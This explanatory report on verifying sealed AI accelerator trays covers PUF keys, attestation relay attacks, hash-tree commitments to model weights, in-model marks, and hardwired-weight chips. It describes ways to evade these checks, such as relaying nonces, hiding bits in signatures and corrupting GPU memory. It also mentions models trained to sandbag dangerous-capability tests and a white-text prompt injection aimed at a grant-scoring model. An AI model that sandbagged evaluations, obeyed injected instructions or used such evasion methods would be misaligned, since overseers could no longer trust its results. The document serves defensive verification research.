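Under the same proposal, inspectors would test about one in a thousand finished devices much more thoroughly, and image their chips in detail to compare them with the design. The table shows the chance of catching at least one altered device at that sampling rate. The last column assumes the imaging misses half of the alterations.

| Altered devices | Chance of detection if imaging finds every alteration | If it finds half |
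|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

Destroying a sample of 100 accelerators from a fleet of 100,000, at $30,000 each, costs $3 million, or 0.1% of the fleet's price. But the sample gives almost no protection against a manufacturer that alters ten devices for one customer.

Even the last column may be optimistic for the accelerators. Harack and colleagues point out that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image all of it without destroying it. The destructive method is to photograph a layer, remove it and photograph the next, and they are unsure whether that is feasible for a whole chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one chip does not guarantee that another is clean.

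Inspectors also need a design to compare the images with. An open-source auditable processor would provide one without requiring NVIDIA to publish its accelerator designs. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using FPGAs, chips that customers configure after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure should make irregularities easier to see. The same logic can also be arranged on the chip in many different ways, so it is hard to plant a flaw in the right place.

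A published design can still contain a deliberate weakness. *International Security Applications* cites speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. A weakness in an enclosure might be harder to find than one in a cipher, because physical protection is a much less established science. The proposed answer is for designers from rival states to work together and justify every choice to each other, so that any choice without a good reason stands out.

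### A key that nobody has seen

A manufacturer can't leak a key it never knew. Bellemare calls the goal of generating such a key "oblivious generation" and considers PUFs a good candidate for it. A factory that writes a key into the chip's fuses has seen that key, whereas with a PUF the manufacturer can neither choose nor predict the response.

The manufacturer can still measure the cover, and equipment that can read a response can also save it. With the 2019 capacitive cover, the verifier has to trust that the factory discarded the key. The tray should therefore enrol the cover itself. It would measure the cover, compute the helper data and generate the signing key internally, then release only the helper data, the encrypted signing key and the public key.

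This makes the enrolment circuit the main concern. A dishonest circuit could generate the signing key from a number the manufacturer knows, and the public key would look normal. Hiding the secret from the manufacturer therefore works only if the chip can be shown to match an honest design. Bellemare lists hiding the secret and verifying the chip as separate research challenges, and says that the security limits of PUFs need more study.

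An earlier academic design, Sanctum, used a PUF for attestation and assumed an "honest-but-curious" manufacturer, which might try to read the secret but would build the chip as designed. That assumption seems about right for a model's owner but too generous for a treaty partner.

### Mutual verification between states

Harack and colleagues propose that rival states jointly verify any equipment they both depend on. They start with the hardware because evidence about software is unreliable if the chip producing it is compromised.

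For advanced chips, the two states would have to supervise design and production together. But the leading companies guard those processes as trade secrets, and their governments would see disclosure as a security risk. The alternative is to use chips simple enough to examine after production. Harack and colleagues say that single-layer chips with much larger features can be imaged reliably. Such chips would be slower, but the accelerator could remain an advanced, untrusted chip if a simple, trusted one checked what passes in and out of it.

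The two states could develop this equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification. They could also develop it in public and pay large prizes to anyone who finds a flaw. Harack and colleagues think public testing could be more thorough than even a great power could manage alone. A prize is less likely to attract an intelligence agency that would rather keep a flaw for its own use, but it might motivate someone else to find the same flaw.

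If the states can't agree on a single trusted chip, each could supply its own. *International Security Applications* proposes passing every output through two processors, one from each bloc, that follow the same specification. The device would lock if their results differed. Each bloc could also build one of two nested enclosures. The duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost. Heat from the tray would also have to pass through a second wall.

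Duplicate processors create a risk of sabotage, because either bloc could stop the tray by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors and a majority vote, which requires a third supplier that is independent of the other two.

In a cheaper arrangement, each bloc builds the enclosures for the other's accelerators. The verifier then has a strong incentive to make a good enclosure, and it doesn't have to trust the operator's factory record. But the operator has to keep a sealed box built by a rival in its data centre.

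### A genuine reply for the wrong machine

Even if the factory record is perfect, an operator can deceive the verifier by relaying its request to another machine. The operator could keep the sealed tray in one room and do the real work on an unsealed machine in another. When the verifier sends a nonce to the machine doing the work, the operator forwards it to the sealed tray, which signs it, and returns the signature. The signature is valid, and the fresh nonce proves that it was made after the verifier sent the request, but neither proves that it came from the machine the verifier meant to check.

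*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes this relay attack for ordinary servers. When several machines have the same trusted configuration, a malicious program can pass an attestation request to another legitimate machine and present the resulting evidence as its own. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that attestation certifies what code is running but not where, so an attacker can combine valid reports from different machines. This matters more now that physical attacks are cheap. The paper cites attacks on the connection between processor and memory that cost less than $1,000.

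One defence is to accept only particular devices. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an organisation signs a certificate for the identity number of each of its processors. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the number in the report with the one in the certificate. A report from a machine outside the organisation fails, even if the attacker has stolen that machine's key, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the machine's number. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds.

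Sakurai assumes that the organisation guards its machines and excludes attackers with physical access. The tray's operator is such an attacker, so the verifier would need the list that the witnesses made at enrolment, not one from the operator. With that list, the operator could no longer use one sealed tray to reply in place of another. The operator could still run the work on an unsealed machine and have the sealed tray reply, since the verifier would know that the tray was intact but not that the work was running on it.

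### Deadlines and location checks

Forwarding a message takes time, so the verifier could set a deadline. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds and the tray needs at least s of them to produce it, the tray is at most

d = 150 × (t − s) kilometres

away. The operator can make the tray look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer unless the signing goes faster than the verifier thinks.

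Slow signatures weaken a timing check. Sakurai cites a delay of about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip found on many circuit boards. An operator who could get the same signature in 50 milliseconds would have 500 milliseconds left, enough to forward the message to anywhere on Earth and back. The verifier would do better to time a short exchange that needs almost no calculation and have the tray sign a record of it afterwards.

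Even then, a deadline can't show which of two machines in the same hall produced the reply. Forwarding the nonce to a rack 3 metres away adds 20 nanoseconds for the round trip, far less than the ordinary variation in a data centre's network delay. Timing could still show that a tray has not left the country, if the verifier has a trusted server nearby.

A location check can also depend on somebody at the site. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's report with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, to show that both came from the same chassis. This suits a customer who trusts a large cloud company but not the firm renting its machines. It does little for the tray's verifier, because the tray's operator may own the building. *PRA-TLS* also ties its evidence to a TPM, but explicitly excludes from its threat model an attacker who moves the module to another machine.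 The tray's operator could move the module if it were outside the seal.

Location can also be sensitive. Harack and colleagues warn that locating military hardware accurately could expose it to attack, and suggest that less precise methods may help.

### Tying the key to the work

The most effective defence makes forwarding pointless. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states that, for cloud services, the environment a client approves must also be the one that receives the client's data. Its design ties each attestation to the current connection.

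In controlled deployment, only a key inside the enclosure can decrypt the weights, so the unsealed machine can't read the model, no matter how many nonces the operator forwards.

Petrie and Aarne describe a trusted hardware component, which they call an interlock, that would do this for all traffic. It sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. It encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and sends its session key only to approved devices. They estimate that encrypting traffic to the wider network would take calculations equal to about 0.5% of an H100's capacity, and encrypting the faster links between accelerators about 3%. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead.

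Each interlock uses one session key for all its recipients, so an intruder who breached one tray could read, and perhaps forge, messages from every tray that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest occasional signatures with the private key to expose forgeries, but these would not stop the intruder from reading messages.

For a treaty partner, no secret model needs protecting, and the operator may be happy to run its own work on the unsealed machine. The tray could then sign a hash of its recent traffic together with the nonce:

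reply = sign(sk, n, hash(traffic))

If the operator used an idle tray to answer for a busy machine, the operator would have to explain the tray's lack of traffic. The operator could give the tray meaningless work, but this would tie up the sealed accelerators, and cheating on a large scale would tie up many of them. Checking traffic would not reveal a machine that the operator never declared.

### What the operator has to fear

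The operator also has to trust the sealed part. Bellemare quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who uses the term "cop-chip" for a secure processor that the owner can't inspect, and asks what happens if somebody turns it against the owner. Such a part in the tray could copy secrets or shut down the accelerators in a crisis.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad makes the owner's trust part of the definition of a FlexHEG device. The device must never help an authority covertly read or change the owner's data, regardless of later firmware updates. The authority may block certain computations, but only under rules the owner can see, and it must have no secret way to shut down the machine. Petrie and Aarne similarly rule out back doors for surveillance or control.

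The operator can do its own checks by opening randomly chosen trays before they go into service and reading each reply before passing it on. But a reply can still hide a message. Many signature schemes include a random number in every signature, and a compromised tray could choose that number to carry up to about 256 bits to somebody who knows the tray's private key. At one reply a minute, leaking a terabyte of weights would take nearly 60,000 years, but a single reply could carry the key to an encrypted copy of the weights that a spy had already obtained. Signature schemes that allow only one valid signature for each message would close this channel.

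The tray could also send information by varying the delay before each reply. Releasing replies on a fixed schedule, as the network tap does, would prevent this but would also make it impossible to locate the tray by timing. The two sides would have to choose one protection or let a jointly built device do the timing.

If the verifier wants only evidence, the tray doesn't need a mechanism for disabling the accelerators, and leaving that mechanism out removes the danger of a shutdown. If an agreement requires operating licences, *International Security Applications* warns that a bloc that designed the licensing processor could build in flaws to restrict its rival's chips. Harack and colleagues note that the operator's own side could issue the licences in a way the verifier can observe.

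### Devices that may not send data out

Some operators will not allow any reply. A military site may have no outside connection, or only a data diode, a link physically limited to carrying data in one direction. Davidad wants FlexHEG's functions to work in both settings, partly so that very dangerous AI systems have no route out. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone can reliably verify a facility with no connection.

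Some checks don't need a reply, because the device can act on the result itself. If data may flow in, a model's owner can send weights that the tray can decrypt only when its cover is intact. Davidad suggests that a device could work out its position from authenticated satellite signals without sending anything. An authenticated signal proves which satellite sent it, but an operator could receive it elsewhere and relay it to the tray by cable. The tray would therefore also need its own accurate clock to detect the delay.

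These methods can protect the owner's model, but they give a distant treaty partner no information. The partner could wait for an inspection. *International Security Applications* suggests that devices log when they are switched on and off, and that the operator explain any gaps in the log when inspectors come.

The partner could also send a small hardware token to audit the server. Before shipping the token, the verifier loads it with secrets that nobody else has. Once the token is in the room, the verifier sends a nonce in through the diode. The token exchanges messages with the server over a local cable, checks the server's signed measurements, and computes a short code from the nonce and a shared secret. It displays the code to a camera whose picture the verifier can see. A 16-byte code once a day comes to less than 6 kilobytes a year, which is too little to carry a model. The operator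 still has to make sure the camera shows nothing else.

The token also needs protection, because someone left alone with it for long enough may be able to insert code after it has checked its own software at start-up, and then make it approve anything. The verifier can ship the token in a tamper-evident envelope and watch on camera as staff open the envelope. A token that erases its secrets when disturbed would be safer in transit, but it needs constant power, and a loose cable can trigger the erasure by accident.

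The token also cannot detect whether somebody has opened the server next to it. It checks the software, but for the hardware it relies on a reviewer who inspected the room during set-up and certified that the server's key belongs there. The code on the camera will still be correct even if that reviewer was careless or dishonest.

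## What does a passed check say about the model inside?

A tray can be sealed, genuine and free of planted flaws and still run a model the verifier never approved. The factory seals the enclosure before anyone loads a model. The tray normally reads the weights from a file in storage when it starts, so an operator can replace the file over the network without opening the enclosure. The tray then signs the next nonce as usual.

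The reverse can also happen. An operator who drills into a tray to copy the weights may leave every one of them unchanged.

Even a well-designed sealed device has to accept some changes. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a FlexHEG device could be required to install new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months, and that its auditable processor would block the accelerator if it didn't. These updates would deliver security fixes, but whoever controls them can also change what the device does. An intruder who takes over the software that staff use to install models and restart servers can do the same. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security firm Eclypsium of how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

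### Committing to a set of weights

A device can identify its weights without revealing them by signing a hash of the weight file, much as the network tap sends the verifier hashes instead of data. But a single hash over the whole file can be checked only after the device has read all of it. Designers therefore divide the file into blocks and build a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree. For a file with four blocks, b₁ to b₄, the tree is

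hᵢ = H(bᵢ)

r = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and r is the root. The device stores the intermediate hashes beside the file. To check block 3, it hashes the block, joins the result to the stored h₄ and hashes again, joins that to the stored hash for blocks 1 and 2, and hashes once more. If the answer is r, the block is correct. An attacker could alter both the block and the stored hashes, but the answer would then no longer be r.

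Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in protected virtual machines, uses such a tree in a tool called Modelwrap. Each block is 4 kilobytes, and each branch joins 128 hashes instead of two. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but checking any one of them takes at most five hashes.

Modelwrap first downloads a particular version of a model, packs it into a read-only disk image and computes the root. For a public model, anyone can repeat this and should get the same root.

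Tinfoil then adds the root to the start-up settings of the virtual machine's operating system. The processor measures those settings when the machine starts, so its signed report covers the root before the machine reads any weights.

When the program running the model reads the weights, the operating system checks each block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data. Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013.

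The tray could do the same, using the signing key that its enclosure unlocks:

reply = sign(sk, n, m, r)

where n is the nonce and m is the measurement of the software. A model's owner can compute r from its own copy of the weights. A treaty partner can't, but it can tell whether r is the same as last month. Tinfoil describes this use for private models, whose users can confirm that they get the same model each time without seeing it. To hide the weights from Tinfoil too, the model's owner can encrypt the disk image and release the key only after attestation.

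The method adds little overhead. The tree increases the file size by about 0.8%, because each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash. Packing the 554-gigabyte model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and each version has to be packed only once. Loading a model from a fast drive takes up to about 80% longer, but the model then runs at full speed.

It works only for weights that stay fixed. A tray training a model changes the weights at every step, so it could at most sign a new root for each version it saves.

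### Tying the hash to the weights in use

A root in a signed report doesn't show which model is running if a dishonest program can report the hash of an approved file and then run a different one. Besides the root, the report therefore has to cover the code that checks the blocks and the program that runs the model, which could otherwise read the approved weights, discard them and fetch others over the network.

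The timing of the check also matters. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue together with a list of every file's hash. The signature shows that a download is authentic, but someone who controls the server could change the files after the check. Modelwrap detects such changes by checking each block as the machine reads it.

Another gap is that Modelwrap stops checking the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. According to Eclypsium, researchers have corrupted weights in an NVIDIA GPU's memory. Restarting the tray would reload and recheck the weights, but an attacker could change them again afterwards.

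Small additions can change a model's behaviour without modifying the file. A common one is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that adjusts the output of the main ones. The instructions given to the model before each conversation also affect its behaviour. A useful commitment has to include both adapters and instructions, or the measured software has to refuse any that are not on an approved list.

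The hash reveals a change of model that the seal would not detect. The seal is still needed to protect the code that checks the hash, because an operator who could reach the processor inside the tray could forge the root.

A zero-knowledge proof would depend much less on the hardware. It proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the verifier can check it without seeing the model. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers such proofs still far too computationally intensive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

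### Marks placed in the model

Phones and other small devices often have too little protected memory to hold a whole model. In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a check for such devices that covers only a few parts of the model at a time. It is meant to help device makers stop resellers and users from replacing the built-in model with an unauthorised one.

A language model consists of a stack of similar layers called transformer blocks. Before the device ships, its maker feeds a set of test sentences through the model and slightly adjusts the weights, so that a secret calculation on each block's output gives a chosen string of bits, called the block's mark. Blocks whose output has the largest peaks get shorter marks, because changes there would do more harm to the model.

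A protected area of the device's processor picks some blocks at random after every 100 tokens the model produces. It copies them into its own memory, runs the test sentences through them and reads the marks. If any bit is wrong, it stops the model.

In tests on six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, the device read every mark correctly, and the marks barely affected the models' quality. Checking increased the time per token by 17–20% on average and the energy by about 14%. Running the entire model inside the protected area, a piece at a time, increased the time by 484–633%.

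If an attacker has altered t of the model's L blocks and each check examines k, the chance of escaping r checks is

P = ( C(L − t, k) / C(L, k) )ʳ

If an attacker alters two of a model's 28 blocks and each check examines two blocks, the attacker has a 22% chance of going undetected in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, and less than a one-in-a-million chance over ten such conversations. The formula assumes that an altered block always fails the check, but a small change might leave the block's mark intact.

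The marks are also short, totalling 20 bits according to Zhang and colleagues. An unauthorised model with the same architecture still got 78% of the bits right, so the check works only if it requires every bit to be right. If the 20 bits cover all 32 blocks of the tested model, a check of four blocks reads only two or three bits. The unauthorised model would then pass a single check about half the time, though it would be very unlikely to pass ten in a row.

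They assume that the attacker can't tamper with the protected area and doesn't know the weights. A sealed tray might satisfy the first assumption. The second is reasonable when a model's owner places the marks and the operator never sees the weights, but not when a state runs its own model. That state would also have to either let its rival adjust the weights or place the marks itself, in which case it would know how to copy them. They also rely on other defences to deal with added adapters, by confirming that the model being run is the one that passed.

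### Comparing outputs exactly

A verifier could also judge a model by what it produces. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tests a related check on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, with a Hailo-8L accelerator attached. The test checks embeddings rather than a language model's weights. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text and help a language model find relevant documents. A dishonest publisher could supply genuine documents with false embeddings, so that the model finds the wrong ones.

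The device recomputes each embedding and compares it bit by bit with the one supplied. Checking eight embeddings a second slowed the language model running alongside by 1.3%, compared with 23–31% when the main processor did the checking.

Exact comparison works only if an unmodified device always gives the same answer. The Hailo chip did so in five repetitions, with three batch sizes and after restarting the program. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did not test whether a second chip of the same type would give the same answers as the first. Their measurements therefore support comparing a device's results with its own earlier results, but not yet with results from a publisher's machine.

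Allowing a tolerance instead would be dangerous. The chip uses low-precision arithmetic, so even when it is unmodified, its results differ so much from high-precision ones that the verifier would have to accept embeddings pointing up to 38° away from the reference. Within that tolerance, an attacker could hide the correct document for essentially every question tested. In an experiment with the same tolerance, the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 35%.

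To apply this to the tray, a verifier could send test questions and compare the model's outputs with recorded ones. The model's owner can compute the right outputs, but a treaty partner has no copy of the weights and would need somebody else to compute them. The tests would also have to look like ordinary requests, because otherwise the operator could keep the approved model in storage and use it only for test questions.

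| | Hash tree | Marks in the model | Exact outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Modelwrap | AttestLLM | Embeddings on a Hailo-8L |
| What the device checks | Every block of the file as it loads | A random sample of transformer blocks while the model runs | Embeddings of particular texts |
| Reported cost | Loading takes about 80% longer | 17–20% more time per token | 1.3% of the speed of a language model beside it |
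| What it can miss | Changes in GPU memory after loading | Small changes that leave the marks intact | Changes that don't affect the outputs tested |

The hash tree is the best starting point for the tray. It covers every weight, adds almost no overhead once the model is running, and doesn't require the verifier to alter the model or know its outputs.

### Weights fixed in the chip

If the weights are part of the chip's circuits, an operator can't replace them with a new file. The Canadian company Taalas has built such a chip, the HC1, which contains Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the chip can't run any other model, and that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers need to change to build one for a new model. Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into a chip in about two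 months.

Checking the chip's identity then also checks its main weights, provided the factory record correctly states which model the chip contains. The verifier no longer has to trust the software that loads the weights from a file.

However, the model's behaviour is not completely fixed. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* says the HC1 accepts low-rank adapters, and Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* says the chip keeps these extra weights in ordinary on-chip memory. A verifier would still need a hash of the adapters, or a version of the chip that can't load any.

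Fixed weights have a serious drawback for a model's owner. A tray that loses its keys when opened makes encrypted weights unreadable, but it can't erase weights built into the circuits. An attacker with enough time and equipment might be able to recover them by photographing the layers that differ between models. This matters less to a treaty partner, who wants to know what the chip runs and has no secret to protect. Both the owner and the partner would find it hard to correct a dangerous fault in the model, because that could require a new chip.

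The HC1 is a working chip. In February 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) linked to a public chatbot running on it, and Taalas also offered a beta service for developers. SiliconANGLE describes the HC1 as a test chip and says its successor, the HC2, is aimed at models with about 20 billion parameters. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for up to about $2.9 billion, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. Neither Bajic's announcement nor AMD's mentions a sealed enclosure or attestation, so a verifier can't yet buy a device that combines these features with fixed weights.

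### What the check still gives away

The reply doesn't contain the weights, but it reveals other information that an operator may want to keep private. Each tray signs with its own key, so the verifier can track that tray for years. If trays reply every few minutes, the verifier learns when each one is running, how often it restarts and roughly how reliable the operator's equipment is. A check with a tight deadline also reveals the tray's approximate location, and the network address may reveal it even without a tight deadline.

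The root reveals more. If the operator uses a public model, the verifier can identify it by computing the roots of all the well-known ones and finding the match. If the model is private, the verifier still learns which trays share it and when the operator replaces it. If a thousand trays restart with the same new root on the same night, the operator has probably released a new model.

The operator can prevent the first kind of matching by adding a block of secret random data to the file before computing the root. The root then matches no public model but still shows whether the file has changed. Using a different random block for each tray would also hide which trays share a model. But the verifier can then no longer recognise an approved public model without the operator's help.

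Petrie and colleagues propose having devices combine their detailed records into a general claim, for example that a training run used less than a certain amount of computation. The same method could produce one signed statement that all 10,000 trays in a cluster are intact and run models from the approved list. This would reveal little about individual trays, but the verifier would have to trust the device that combined the replies and couldn't investigate a single failure without asking for more detail.

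### Why a matching hash does not mean a safe model

A root identifies a set of weights but provides no assessment of them. If a developer accidentally trained a model to give dangerous advice, the tray would load it correctly and sign its root every day. If the model is private, the verifier may not even know what kind of model it is.

Somebody therefore has to test the model and tie the result to the root. Petrie and colleagues suggest running the test inside the sealed device, which could release the score and nothing else. The verifier would then know that the model in use is the one that got that score. But a developer can train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues say that making tests robust against this is a very difficult open problem. The devices might be able to verify that no such training took place, though doing so without exposing private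 information is also very hard.

Even a good model can produce a bad result from a bad input. Bicakci considers a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. An applicant could hide an instruction to give the highest score in white text on a white page. The right model would still be running on an untouched machine, and every signature would be valid. Bicakci's design screens documents for such instructions and signs a record that links the application, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An auditor can use the record to establish what happened, but has to judge separately whether the score was fair.

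Lawful use is even harder to establish, because the same weights can help a company find flaws in its own software or in somebody else's. The measured software could include a filter that blocks forbidden requests, and the signed report would then show that the filter was running, but not how many forbidden requests got past it. To learn that, the verifier would need evidence about the requests themselves, which operators and their customers have good reason to keep private.
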